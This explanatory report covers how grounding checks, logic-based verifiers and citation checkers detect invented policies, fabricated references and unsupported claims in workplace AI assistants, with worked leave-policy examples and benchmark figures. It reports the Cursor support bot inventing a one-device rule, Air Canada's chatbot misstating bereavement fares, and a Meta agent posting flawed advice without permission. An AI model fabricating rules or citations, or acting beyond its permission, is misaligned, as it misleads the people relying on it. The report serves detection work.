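# Detecting fabricated citations, invented procedures and unsupported policy statements in workplace AI assistants

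## How a workplace assistant answers and what a grounding check compares

A workplace assistant is an AI system that answers employees' questions, usually from the company's own documents, such as HR policies, IT procedures, product manuals and internal wikis. Vendors often call it a "copilot". A language model writes the answers, which read equally well whether or not the documents support them. Some answers cite a document that does not exist. Others add a step that no procedure contains or state a rule that the company never made. Customer-facing bots at Air Canada and the software firm Cursor have publicly invented rules in this way.

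A grounding check is an automatic test of whether the documents behind an answer support it. It runs after the model writes the answer and before the employee reads it. Its value depends on what it compares, how many bad answers it misses and how many good ones it wrongly flags. Most published measurements come from public benchmarks, scholarly citations and customer service, so the few studies from inside companies deserve extra attention.

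### From question to answer

Workplace assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a document collection and gives the model the extracts it finds, called source passages, so that the model relies less on what it learned in training.

Microsoft's *Enhance AI responses by using Retrieval Augmented Generation* describes four steps in Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own assistants. The system first rewrites the employee's question as a search query, using the last ten turns of the conversation. It then searches every document source the company has connected and takes the top three results from each. A model writes an answer from those results and adds citations. Finally, the system automatically checks the answer for harmful content and grounding.

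The second step can miss the right passage for several reasons. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses only material that the employee already has permission to open, so two colleagues who ask the same question can get answers based on different passages. In Copilot Studio, the standard search of SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, handles files only up to 15 MB. If the right policy is in a larger file, or ranks fourth or lower in the search results, the model never receives it.

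*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of this kind at Bloomberg, the financial data company. It searched wikis, policy manuals, knowledge-base articles and product documentation. Over a month, 55 employees in support, operations, compliance and other roles used it in their daily work, and it processed about 4,000 queries. The model was prompted to cite the web address of each document it used and to list the addresses at the end. It therefore generated citations the same way it generated the rest of its text, and nothing in the design ensured that an address matched a real document.

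### Why good passages do not prevent additions

The Bloomberg prompt also instructed the model to answer only from the retrieved documents and supplied a fixed reply to use if they were insufficient. Employees still received plausible links that were not among those documents. They also received misattributed references, which cited real documents that did not contain the content in question.

Kabra and colleagues then tested two open models from Meta's Llama family on about 500 questions from the pilot. With an ordinary instruction to cite sources, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's contained at least one link from outside the retrieved documents. With an instruction to cite after every sentence, the figures were 54% and 23%. The larger model's increase is close to the margin of error, but the smaller model's is large and suggests that demanding more citations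 can produce more invented ones. Both models are well behind what a company can buy in late 2026, so these rates will not apply to current products.

The simplest cause of added material is a gap in the passages. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models three-part questions along with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. When the models were told only that this was their reference material, they made claims about 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and to say where it ran out cut those rates to zero and 6%.

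The remaining errors were subtler. The models strengthened claims in the material, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. Dropping "most" or "may" from a company policy can change who is entitled to what. Mohammadi's figures for this error are uncertain. One model judge (a language model prompted to assess the answers) flagged added claims in 2% and 8% of the covered parts, while a stronger judge flagged them in 17% and 19% of the same parts. The pilot had only 30 cases, and one person wrote the material and labelled the samples. Its reference texts were also short and tidy, unlike Bloomberg's, which may partly explain why a similar instruction did not protect the Bloomberg assistant.

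Better search would supply some missing information, but not all errors come from missing information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted benchmark questions by whether the passages held enough information to answer them. Even when the passages were sufficient, the models of that time answered a non-trivial fraction of the questions incorrectly.

To explain unsupported text, *ReDeEP* (2024) distinguishes between a model's attention heads, which can copy information from the supplied text, and its feed-forward layers, which hold knowledge from training. According to the summary of this account in *InterpDetect* (2025), unsupported text often arises when the later feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge and attention gives the retrieved text too little weight. For example, a model trained on thousands of companies' leave policies can mix parts of a typical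 policy into an answer about this company's.

Still, models often follow the passages they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied text at least 94% of the time when it conflicted with what they had learned, though this is reassuring only if the text is right.

### Where the check sits and what it compares

Microsoft's *Enforce Runtime Groundedness Detection* describes the usual arrangement. The program that coordinates the assistant sends the finished answer to a detection service, along with the source documents that the model received. The service reports which parts of the answer the documents support, and can also return a corrected version. The company's developers decide whether to apply the correction silently, send the answer to a person for review, or block the answer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*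 (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor FlowX.AI, calls a version of this the mainstream pattern of 2026. In that version, the system retrieves documents, generates an answer, scores it, and refuses or searches again if the score is too low. The scoring may use string matching, signals from inside the model or a model judge, but it still compares the answer with the source documents.

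A grounding check tests whether the context supports an answer. It can't compare the answer with facts outside that context unless somebody builds in access to them. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defined this kind of support as "attributable to identified sources". Joren and colleagues paraphrase the test as whether the answer to a question is A "given the information in" the context.

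Studies differ on what counts as support. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a study of summaries, separates sentences that a document supports explicitly from those it entails without spelling out every part. It does not count a sentence as fabricated if general world knowledge backs it up. Mohammadi is stricter and counts an added claim even when it is true. The stricter definition suits company rules better, because general knowledge can establish that 30 November falls before the end of the year but not how much leave a particular employer lets people keep. An unsupported claim is therefore one that the source passages contradict or do not contain, even if it is true.

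### A leave question, claim by claim

Suppose an employee asks how much annual leave she can carry into next year. The search returns the right passage, which allows employees to carry over up to five days and requires them to write to the HR service desk by 30 November.

The assistant answers that she can carry over up to ten days with her manager's approval, under "HR-112, section 4.3". It adds that she should choose "Carry-over" in the HR portal and that the deadline is 30 November.

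A check is more useful if it splits this answer into claims, meaning statements that one can check separately, than if it gives the whole answer a single verdict, which would be "unsupported".

| Claim in the answer | Content of the source passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is ten days | The limit is five days | Unsupported: contradicted |
| The manager's approval is the condition | Nothing about managers | Unsupported: not in the source |
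| The rule is in HR-112, section 4.3 | No such reference, and no such section exists in the company | Fabricated reference |
| Choose "Carry-over" in the HR portal | Nothing about a portal | Invented step |
| The deadline is 30 November | The deadline is 30 November | Supported |

The labels follow a rule from *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a deployed system for maintaining documentation. The system's model judge compares each claim in a support response with an expert's answer and labels it "correct", "incorrect" or "unverifiable". If the expert's answer doesn't address a point, the judge must label the claim unverifiable rather than correct. Without that rule, a lenient judge could accept the claim about the manager's approval because the passage doesn't rule it out and many companies require it.

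Splitting an answer into claims can itself go wrong. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives an example from a news summary. The paper's software left a woman's arrest date, which the source lacked, in the same claim as the prison term she faced, which the source confirmed. A single verdict then had to cover both facts. The first sentence of the leave answer carries the same risk because it combines the limit, the approval and the reference.

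The reference also needs a different lookup from the other claims. The source passage can show only that HR-112 is not in the retrieved material. The software has to check the company's document register to establish that the section does not exist. If HR-112 existed but covered travel expenses, the citation would be a misattributed reference, which somebody could detect only by opening the document.

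The answer also leaves out that the employee has to write to the HR service desk. The table has no row for this omission, and a claim-by-claim check would miss it because it examines only what the answer states. The check would still flag the invented portal step. But if the answer had given only the correct limit and deadline, it would have passed, and the employee could still have lost her five days.

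### Supported is not the same as true

Suppose the rule used to be ten days with a manager's approval, but the company cut the limit to five last year and left the old policy in the document store. If the search returns the old version, the claim about ten days is wrong, but it correctly passes the check because the answer faithfully summarizes the passage.

*ContextNest* (2026), a paper from a vendor of document-governance software, gives a small example of this error. One of its 30 questions about a synthetic company archive concerned the error format used by the company's programming interfaces. A search that included archived versions returned the retired standard, and the model confidently described the retired format. The example shows how the error can arise, but not how common it is. Across all 30 questions, the search that included archived versions scored 93%, compared with 90%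 for a search restricted to current documents.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured the effect at a larger scale. They collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. They then gave models an outdated document for questions the models had answered correctly without one. The old document overturned 30% of correct answers for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. An outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model. Answers that adopted the old guidance should satisfy a grounding check, because the document given to the model supported them.

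The designer of an assistant therefore faces a tradeoff. An instruction to stay within the documents nearly eliminated gap-filling in Mohammadi's pilot, but a similar instruction to follow the documents roughly doubled the damage from old ones in this experiment. The second problem is probably worse inside a company, because the model has no independent information about the carry-over limit that could counter an old policy.

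Ahmed and colleagues found that models adjusted only modestly when they had to work out from the dates on documents whether guidance still applied. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the two largest models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. To get this benefit, a company has to record when each policy lapsed.

A current document may still not apply to the employee asking. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed evaluation scheme for company AI agents, includes a hypothetical leave request in which the search returns an outdated policy, the agent's memory holds an exception once made for somebody else, and the employee's location has a stricter rule. In *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system they built for this kind of problem in Chinese public services.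 Two documents there can have almost identical wording even though one is no longer in force or applies to a different city, and this may not be clear from the passage itself. Their system filters documents by version and scope before the model writes anything. On 200 questions it scored 97.7, against 88.1 for a general-purpose hosted service. The two systems also used different search engines and models, so the gap cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

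Having a second model read the same passages does not solve the problem of wrong search results. Răduță and colleagues point out that when the search fetches a convincing but wrong passage, the model that writes the answer and the model that judges it may both accept the passage.

A grounding check can also flag a true instruction. For example, the HR portal may have a "Carry-over" option described in a guide that the search missed. The check then flags the instruction because the source passages do not contain the step. That flag is correct by the definition above, but an employee who has used the option will consider it a mistake. Anyone who counts a check's errors has to decide beforehand whether to judge flags against the source passages or against what is true. Otherwise, the count will mix failures of the check with failures of the search.

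### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Four measures describe how well a check works. Each can refer to whole answers or to single claims.

- Recall is the share of truly unsupported answers that the check flags. Some papers call it the detection rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that the check wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all answers that are unsupported before any check runs.
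- Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

Recall and the false-positive rate describe the check. Precision also depends on the assistant, through the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all answers that are unsupported and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are sound but flagged by mistake, so it is the share of all answers that the check flags.

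If 50 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, the base rate is 5%. A check with 80% recall flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 supported answers. Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, so precision is about 30%. The check is still useful because only 10 of the 865 unflagged answers are unsupported, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all answers.

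The same check looks very different when the assistant makes more errors or fewer.

| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 answers | False flags | Errors that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 35% | 280 | 65 | 70 | 81% |

The last row is close to a real result. Mulakkayala and colleagues ran a trained detector on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a public benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The detector correctly flagged 740 answers and wrongly flagged 176. It missed 203 unsupported answers and correctly left 1,581 alone. That gives a recall of 78.5%, a false-positive rate of 10% and a precision of 80.8%, at a base rate of 34.9%. With the same recall and false-positive rate but a base rate of 5%, precision falls to about 29%. Even that may be optimistic, because the figures come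 from the best of five runs and the detector might do worse on a company's documents or a newer model's errors.

A precision figure means little without the base rate, and few companies know theirs. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of unsupported content between about 6% and 21% for selected models from 2024 and 2025, tested on public material. An assumed base rate of 5% is a little below the lowest of those rates and far below the rate in the Bloomberg test, where at least 18% of the answers produced by prompting alone contained a link from outside the retrieved documents.

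At a base rate of 5% and a recall of 80%, a company that wants four out of five flags to be correct needs a false-positive rate of about 1%. That is hard to reach if the check works claim by claim and flags an answer whenever any claim fails. With a false-positive rate of 2% per claim and independent errors, a sound answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of being flagged.

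## Invented policies: the Cursor support bot and Air Canada

In the two best-known cases of a chatbot inventing a company policy, it misled customers. Cursor had no policy on the matter, while Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the one on the airline's own website. A grounding check would have to catch these two errors in different ways.

### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from the company Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when they contacted customer support, they received an email signed "Sam" calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI support bot, and the company had no such policy.

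The email was specific enough to pass for an official position. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) quotes it as saying that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The recipient posted about it on Reddit, where other customers believed the rule and said they were cancelling. One ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. About three hours later, the company replied that no such rule existed and that people could use Cursor on several machines. It had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether that change had caused the logouts.

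The user asked about a fault, not about how many devices a subscription covered, but the bot answered with a rule that made the fault look deliberate. A check for policy statements that covered only answers to policy questions would have missed this rule.

Neither account establishes which documents the bot could search. If a help page had expressly allowed use on several machines, the bot's answer would have contradicted it. More likely, the documents did not mention a device limit, because companies rarely write down restrictions they do not impose.

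### Air Canada's bereavement fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, sets out the facts of the Air Canada case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who need to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

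Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well inside the 90 days. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's bereavement travel page it linked to, which excluded requests made after travel was complete. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the reply had included the link.

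Tribunal member Christopher Rivers did not accept the link as a defence. Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. The airline had also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its site. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

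Designers of workplace assistants often rely on the same defence, that the employee can click through to the source. The legal reasoning applies less directly to these assistants because Rivers based the airline's duty of care on the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. An employee misled by an internal assistant would have to argue from a different relationship.

It is also unclear whether a language model invented the reply. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents it as an AI system filling a gap with something plausible, but Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An older chatbot could have given the same reply from a careless or outdated script. In that case, the reply would have matched the script, and only a comparison with the bereavement page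 would have caught the error.

### Evidence from inside companies

Such cases are much harder to find inside companies. An employee who gets a wrong rule can ask a colleague or the HR department, and has little reason to post about it on Reddit. The Bloomberg pilot documented invented links, but it did not trace any employee's decision to an invented policy.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes a Meta engineer who posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. An employee followed its flawed advice, which gave engineers access to data they were not authorized to see. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. The agent gave bad technical advice rather than inventing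 a rule, but the case shows an employee acting on an internal AI system's answer before anyone had checked it.

Cursor now uses AI to answer its own staff. In December 2025, eight months after the support incident, chief executive Michael Truell told a conference that the company had automated about 80% of its employees' support tickets. That figure does not show how often the automated answers are right. Nolan (2025) reports in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* that employees can also ask an AI system any question about the company.

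The nearest substitute for a rate of invented policies again comes from customer service. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at ByteDance from real service data. One set of 1,000 cases covers statements that could get a company into trouble, including 138 cases on "overcommitting", or promising too much. GPT-5.2 made a risky statement of some kind in 40.6% of the set and Gemini 3 Pro in 32.7%. In a separate set of 1,000 cases on fabricated or misused information, GPT-5.2 failed in 16.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 20.1%.

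These were leading models in late 2025, and the researchers designed the sets around likely failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic in a company today. The scoring is also rough, because the fabrication judge's labels matched human labels 82.6% of the time, so it erred about as often as GPT-5.2 did.

### Silence and contradiction

Air Canada's error is easier to catch than Cursor's because the chatbot invited applications after travel, which the airline's web page ruled out. A check that compared the answer with that page could have detected the contradiction, but one that used only other passages about fares might have found no conflict.

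In the Cursor case, no passage contradicted the invented one-device limit, so a check that flags only contradictions would have approved it, along with any other invented rule on a subject that the documents don't cover. To catch such rules, the check has to flag every claim that the passages don't support, even if no passage contradicts it.

That stricter standard raises more false alarms, flagging many harmless answers because they contain greetings, general advice or common knowledge that no company document supports. One remedy is to apply the standard only to claims about what the employee may, must or cannot do. Such claims can be hard to identify. In the Cursor email, the check would have had to recognize a rule stated as part of an explanation.

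When a search finds no support for a claim, it may also have missed the right document. A second search that uses the doubtful claim itself as the query can help show whether this happened or the rule was invented. In the Cursor case, the first search might have looked for pages about logouts, while the second would look for device limits. If the second search also finds nothing, the bot is more likely to have invented the rule, although a badly indexed document could still contain it.

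### The parts of a policy statement

A policy statement states in a sentence or two who the rule covers, what limit it sets, which conditions and exceptions apply, when the employee must act by, and whether a step is optional or compulsory. An assistant can get one of these details wrong while keeping almost all of the original wording.

The table below changes the carry-over rule from the leave example one part at a time. Each changed version would produce a fluent and plausible answer.

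| Part | Source passage | Altered answer | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees | Employees and contractors | A contractor counts on leave that does not exist |
| Limit | Up to five days | Up to ten days | The employee loses the other five |
| Condition | Write to the HR service desk | Get the manager's approval | She asks the wrong person and loses all the days |
| Exception | None | Not during probation | A new employee gives up leave she could have kept |
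| Date | By 30 November | By 31 December | She writes too late |
| Force | Must write | May write | She treats the step as optional |

The assistant's answer, "ten days with your manager's approval", changes both the limit and the condition. "Ten days" alone plainly conflicts with "up to five", but with the approval added, the answer can read as an exception that gives employees ten days instead of the usual five if a manager agrees. A lenient model judge could therefore treat the claim as missing from the passage instead of contradicted by it, and a check that flags only contradictions would approve it.

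The answer would still be wrong if only the number were corrected. "Five days with your manager's approval" gives the right limit, but an employee who followed it might get the approval, never write to the HR service desk, and lose her leave.

Checking each part of an answer separately can also miss errors. Suppose the real policy allowed five days on request and ten with a director's approval. An answer that offered ten days on request would be false, but separate checks could approve it because the number and the procedure both appear in the passage.

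Exceptions cause trouble because they often appear far from the rule they modify. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, encountered this problem in Ryanair's refund policy. A broad rule early in the document denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Later sections list exceptions, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. If a search retrieves only the early rule, the policy will seem to support refusing a refund to a passenger who was denied boarding, and to contradict the correct answer.

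The word "may" is also ambiguous. In the leave policy, it gives permission. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes people who took the delayed flight anyway. No check can settle that by reading the policy more closely, so somebody at the company has to decide what the rule means.

### Testing an answer with logic

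The usual way to apply a policy automatically is to put its wording into a model's prompt, which *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls "policy-as-prompt". Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells an alternative called Automated Reasoning checks. The product translates the policy into logical rules ahead of time, then translates each answer into the same terms and passes both to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together.

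AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives a rule about parental leave as an example:

*If an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, then she is eligible for parental leave.*

The rule has three variables: whether the employee is full-time, how many months she has worked, and whether she is eligible. Suppose she writes that she is full-time and has worked there for 18 months, and the assistant answers that she is eligible. Language models turn the facts in her question into premises and the answer into a claim. The solver then tests whether the rule and the premises could be true while the claim is false. They could not, so the claim follows from the policy and the service returns "valid".

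If the rules imply the opposite of the claim, the result is "invalid". If the rules allow the claim to be either true or false, the result is "satisfiable", and the service supplies one scenario for each case.

A solver applies rules literally. If the employee has worked for only six months and the assistant still says she is eligible, the result under this rule alone is "satisfiable", even though most people would call the answer wrong. The rule describes one way to qualify and does not exclude others. To get "invalid", the company has to add that *only* full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible.

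The carry-over policy needs three rules for the same reason:

1. If an employee may carry over leave, the amount is at most five days.
2. If an employee may carry over leave, she has written to the HR service desk by 30 November.
3. If the amount is at most five days and she has written by 30 November, she may carry it over.

With these rules, and no variable for a manager's approval, the logic gives the following results.

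| Answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You can carry over ten days with your manager's approval | Invalid | Rule 1 excludes ten days |
| You can carry over five days | Satisfiable | True if she writes in time, false if she does not |
| You can carry over five days if you write to the HR service desk by 30 November | Valid | Follows from rule 3 |
| You can carry over five days if you write by 30 November and your manager approves | Valid, with the approval left untranslated | Rule 3 already gives the conclusion |

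The second row shows an advantage of the solver, which detects a kind of omission that a claim-by-claim check misses. The answer holds only under a condition that it leaves out, and the false scenario identifies that condition.

The answer in the last row passes even though it contains an invented condition. Adding a variable for the manager's approval would not necessarily help, because an employee who may carry over leave whenever she writes in time may also do so when she writes in time and her manager approves. To catch the error, the translation has to record that the answer makes approval a *requirement*. The solver would then return "satisfiable", because the rules neither require approval nor forbid requiring it.

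This method would be well suited to Air Canada's error. If the policy excludes applications after travel and the answer allows them, the service returns "invalid". Cursor's error is harder to catch, because a policy that never mentions device limits would probably have no variable for them. In that case the service lists the claim as untranslated, and a "valid" result covers only the text it did translate. AWS advises customers to treat untranslated text as a warning. But the ranking that determines the overall result leaves out untranslated text, so a developer who reads only that result could miss the invented rule.

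The method is most useful where several conditions interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park with a $50 entrance fee, a low-season price, a senior discount, prepaid credits and a tax. A chatbot tells a senior visitor that $35.40 is not enough for a low-season visit. With the full 40% discount the price is $35.75, which seems to confirm the answer. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, but each dollar of credit costs only 60 cents, so the total is about $35.34 and $35.40 is enough. The solver found this option, while two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly approved the chatbot's answer. Both models date from 2025, and current models are much better at such calculations, but the example shows how a plausible explanation can hide a missed combination of rules.

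### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service's general availability in August without describing a test behind the 99% figure. In November, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) changed the wording to "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

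An and colleagues tested the check on 563 questions and answers based on 59 policy documents. They ran each one three times, for 1,689 decisions, and the check wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them. Their paper reports this as 99.4% "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The paper's authors include many of the people who built the service at Amazon. An earlier version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, dates from November 2025.

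A check that approved nothing would score 100% on that measure. This one approved only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Its overall accuracy, counting both kinds of error, was 42.4%. The November announcement therefore has it almost backwards, at least for this test, because the check was very good at holding back incorrect answers but poor at recognizing correct ones.

The paper's "recall" refers to correct answers that the check approved. Counting every answer the check did not approve as flagged is more useful for a company that wants to flag errors. The next table converts the paper's counts this way. It includes SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between several responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model judge.

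| Method | Recall: incorrect answers flagged | False-positive rate: correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 98.2% | 85.1% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 13.7% |

At a base rate of 5%, the strictest version would flag about 857 of every 1,000 answers, and only 49 of those flags would be correct. That is too many false alarms for any HR department to use the check as a warning. The 143 approved answers would be reliable, however, with about one error among them. The check is therefore better suited to approving a minority of answers than to warning about the rest.

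An and colleagues defend the tradeoff by pointing to regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay and the system can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. That argument is reasonable for a loan offer but less convincing for an assistant that answers thousands of routine questions, because people would have to review most of its correct answers.

The test also barely measures the Cursor type of error. The researchers made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing a yes or no. Of the 186 items the check should not have approved, 112 contradicted the policy and 56 lacked a necessary condition. Only 14 came from questions the documents could not answer. The researchers acknowledge that such mechanical changes may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice.

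In the one test on real company policies, the researchers had a language model answer questions using customer-facing documents from six businesses, then ran the check on its answers. The check approved 9% of them before any revision. Without human labels, it is unclear how many of the other 91% were wrong, but such a low approval rate suggests that the benchmark did not exaggerate the check's caution.

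### Errors in translation

The solver's reasoning is mathematically sound. The documentation attributes most unexpected results to the previous step, in which language models translate ordinary sentences into variables and values. If the models translate a sentence incorrectly, the solver correctly checks a claim that the sentence didn't make.

The wording of a variable's description can affect whether the models translate a statement correctly. AWS gives the example of an employee who says she has worked somewhere for two years, when the policy counts service in months. If the description reads only "How long the employee has worked", the models may fail to enter 24. A longer description that tells them to convert years to months makes a correct translation much more likely.

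To catch misreadings, the service has several models translate the same answer and measures how closely the translations agree. In the benchmark, requiring three translations to match cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. The models can still all make the same mistake when a sentence has an obvious but wrong reading.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a different test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a statement into logic, back into ordinary language, and then into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the method traces the error to one of the translation steps and tries to repair it. The researchers tried this on two Texas legal codes, whose wording is probably more careful than that of most company handbooks.

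Disagreement between translations can also reveal a fault in the policy itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that repeatedly translating the same medical-device requirements exposed ambiguities in the text. A company could learn in the same way that its handbook can be read two ways, before an employee relies on the wrong reading.

Another option is to have the language model translate less. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) turn an organization's guidance into formal rules and a list of narrow questions. A model answers each question from the relevant part of a document, and a program applies the rules to the answers. They tested the system by comparing non-disclosure agreements with a company's own negotiating policy. A workplace assistant could divide the work similarly, with questions such as "Does the answer require a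 manager's approval?" That question would expose the invented condition that passed as "valid" in the carry-over example.

Human review of the rules also helps. For the Ryanair policy, An and colleagues compared an automatic translation with one that a person had corrected. On 62 test items, the automatic version approved two of 18 incorrect answers and did not approve 33 of 44 correct ones. The corrected version approved no incorrect answers and did not approve 24 correct ones. The corrections took several hours. The reviewers used some of the test items while making them and held back only about a third, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

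Longer documents take more work. One 274-page text produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, and a company would have to review the affected ones again whenever the policy changed. The service also adds an average of 5 to 15 seconds to each answer. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it handles only US English and reports its findings without blocking anything. For most companies, it is worth using only for a small number of stable rules that employees ask about often and that are expensive to get wrong, such as leave limits, eligibility for benefits and spending approvals.

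## References that do not exist: a test of citation checkers

When an assistant cites "HR-112, section 4.3", software can check whether the company has that document and section without interpreting any policy. Fabricated references therefore look like the easiest of an assistant's errors to catch, although confirming that a reference exists doesn't show that it supports the claim. Most of the evidence comes from scholarly publishing, where authors have submitted papers citing articles that a language model invented. The better checkers there catch most of the invented references, but several also flag a large share of genuine ones.

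### How the benchmark makes false references

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 describe real papers accurately and 1,490 contain an error. The benchmark was needed because GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, had found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and conferences had begun to screen submissions automatically.

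The valid entries come mostly from five large machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the false entries by altering real ones. For example, a program replaced a paper's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, with one that leads nowhere, listed the wrong authors, or changed a word or two in the title. GPT-5.1 wrote some fictional entries from scratch, and the researchers designed others to evade checkers. Another 108 false entries came from real incidents.

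The benchmark sorts the errors into 14 types, by how much work a person would need to find them.

| Work needed | Types of error |
|---|---|
| One lookup or none | DOI that leads nowhere; invented conference or journal; placeholder authors; future date |
| Comparing several details | Real authors with an invented title; wrong conference; another paper's authors; preprint presented as published; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; shortened author list |
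| Close comparison or a wide search | Title wrong by a word or two; realistic but wholly invented paper; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

The test includes roughly equal numbers of each type of false citation so that each can be measured, but real errors are not so evenly distributed. Of 72 real-world false citations that Kim and colleagues classified, 40 were wholly invented papers. In four of the test's 14 types, the cited work exists but its details are wrong, much as an assistant might cite the right policy with the wrong version number. These are not strictly fabricated references, but they make up about a quarter of the test's false entries.

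### What the checkers caught

The main test used 1,119 entries, 606 false and 513 sound. Twelve language models judged each entry without searching. A simpler tool looked up each DOI and applied a few fixed rules, such as rejecting future dates. The table shows four of the results. Its last two columns assume that 2% of references are false, or 20 in every 1,000.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags per 1,000 references | False flags per 1,000 references |
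|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 18 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 18 | 688 |

Sonnet and DeepSeek caught almost the same share of false references, but DeepSeek also flagged seven in ten real papers. If 2% of references are false, Sonnet's precision is about 10% and DeepSeek's is 2.6%. A reviewer would have to check about ten of Sonnet's flags to find one false reference, and about 39 of DeepSeek's.

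The 2% figure is an estimate, and probably a high one for conference papers, since GPTZero found fabricated citations in only 1.1% of the NeurIPS papers. An assistant inside a company could fabricate references much more often, as the invented links in the Bloomberg test showed. At a base rate of 20%, Sonnet's precision would rise to 59%.

The DOI lookup missed so much because it can test only one detail, the DOI, and fewer than half of the sound entries have one. The median language model caught 52% of the entries with another paper's authors and 67% of those with a slightly altered title, but at least 81% of every other main type. Spotting those two kinds of error takes an exact record of the real paper, which a model working from memory often lacks.

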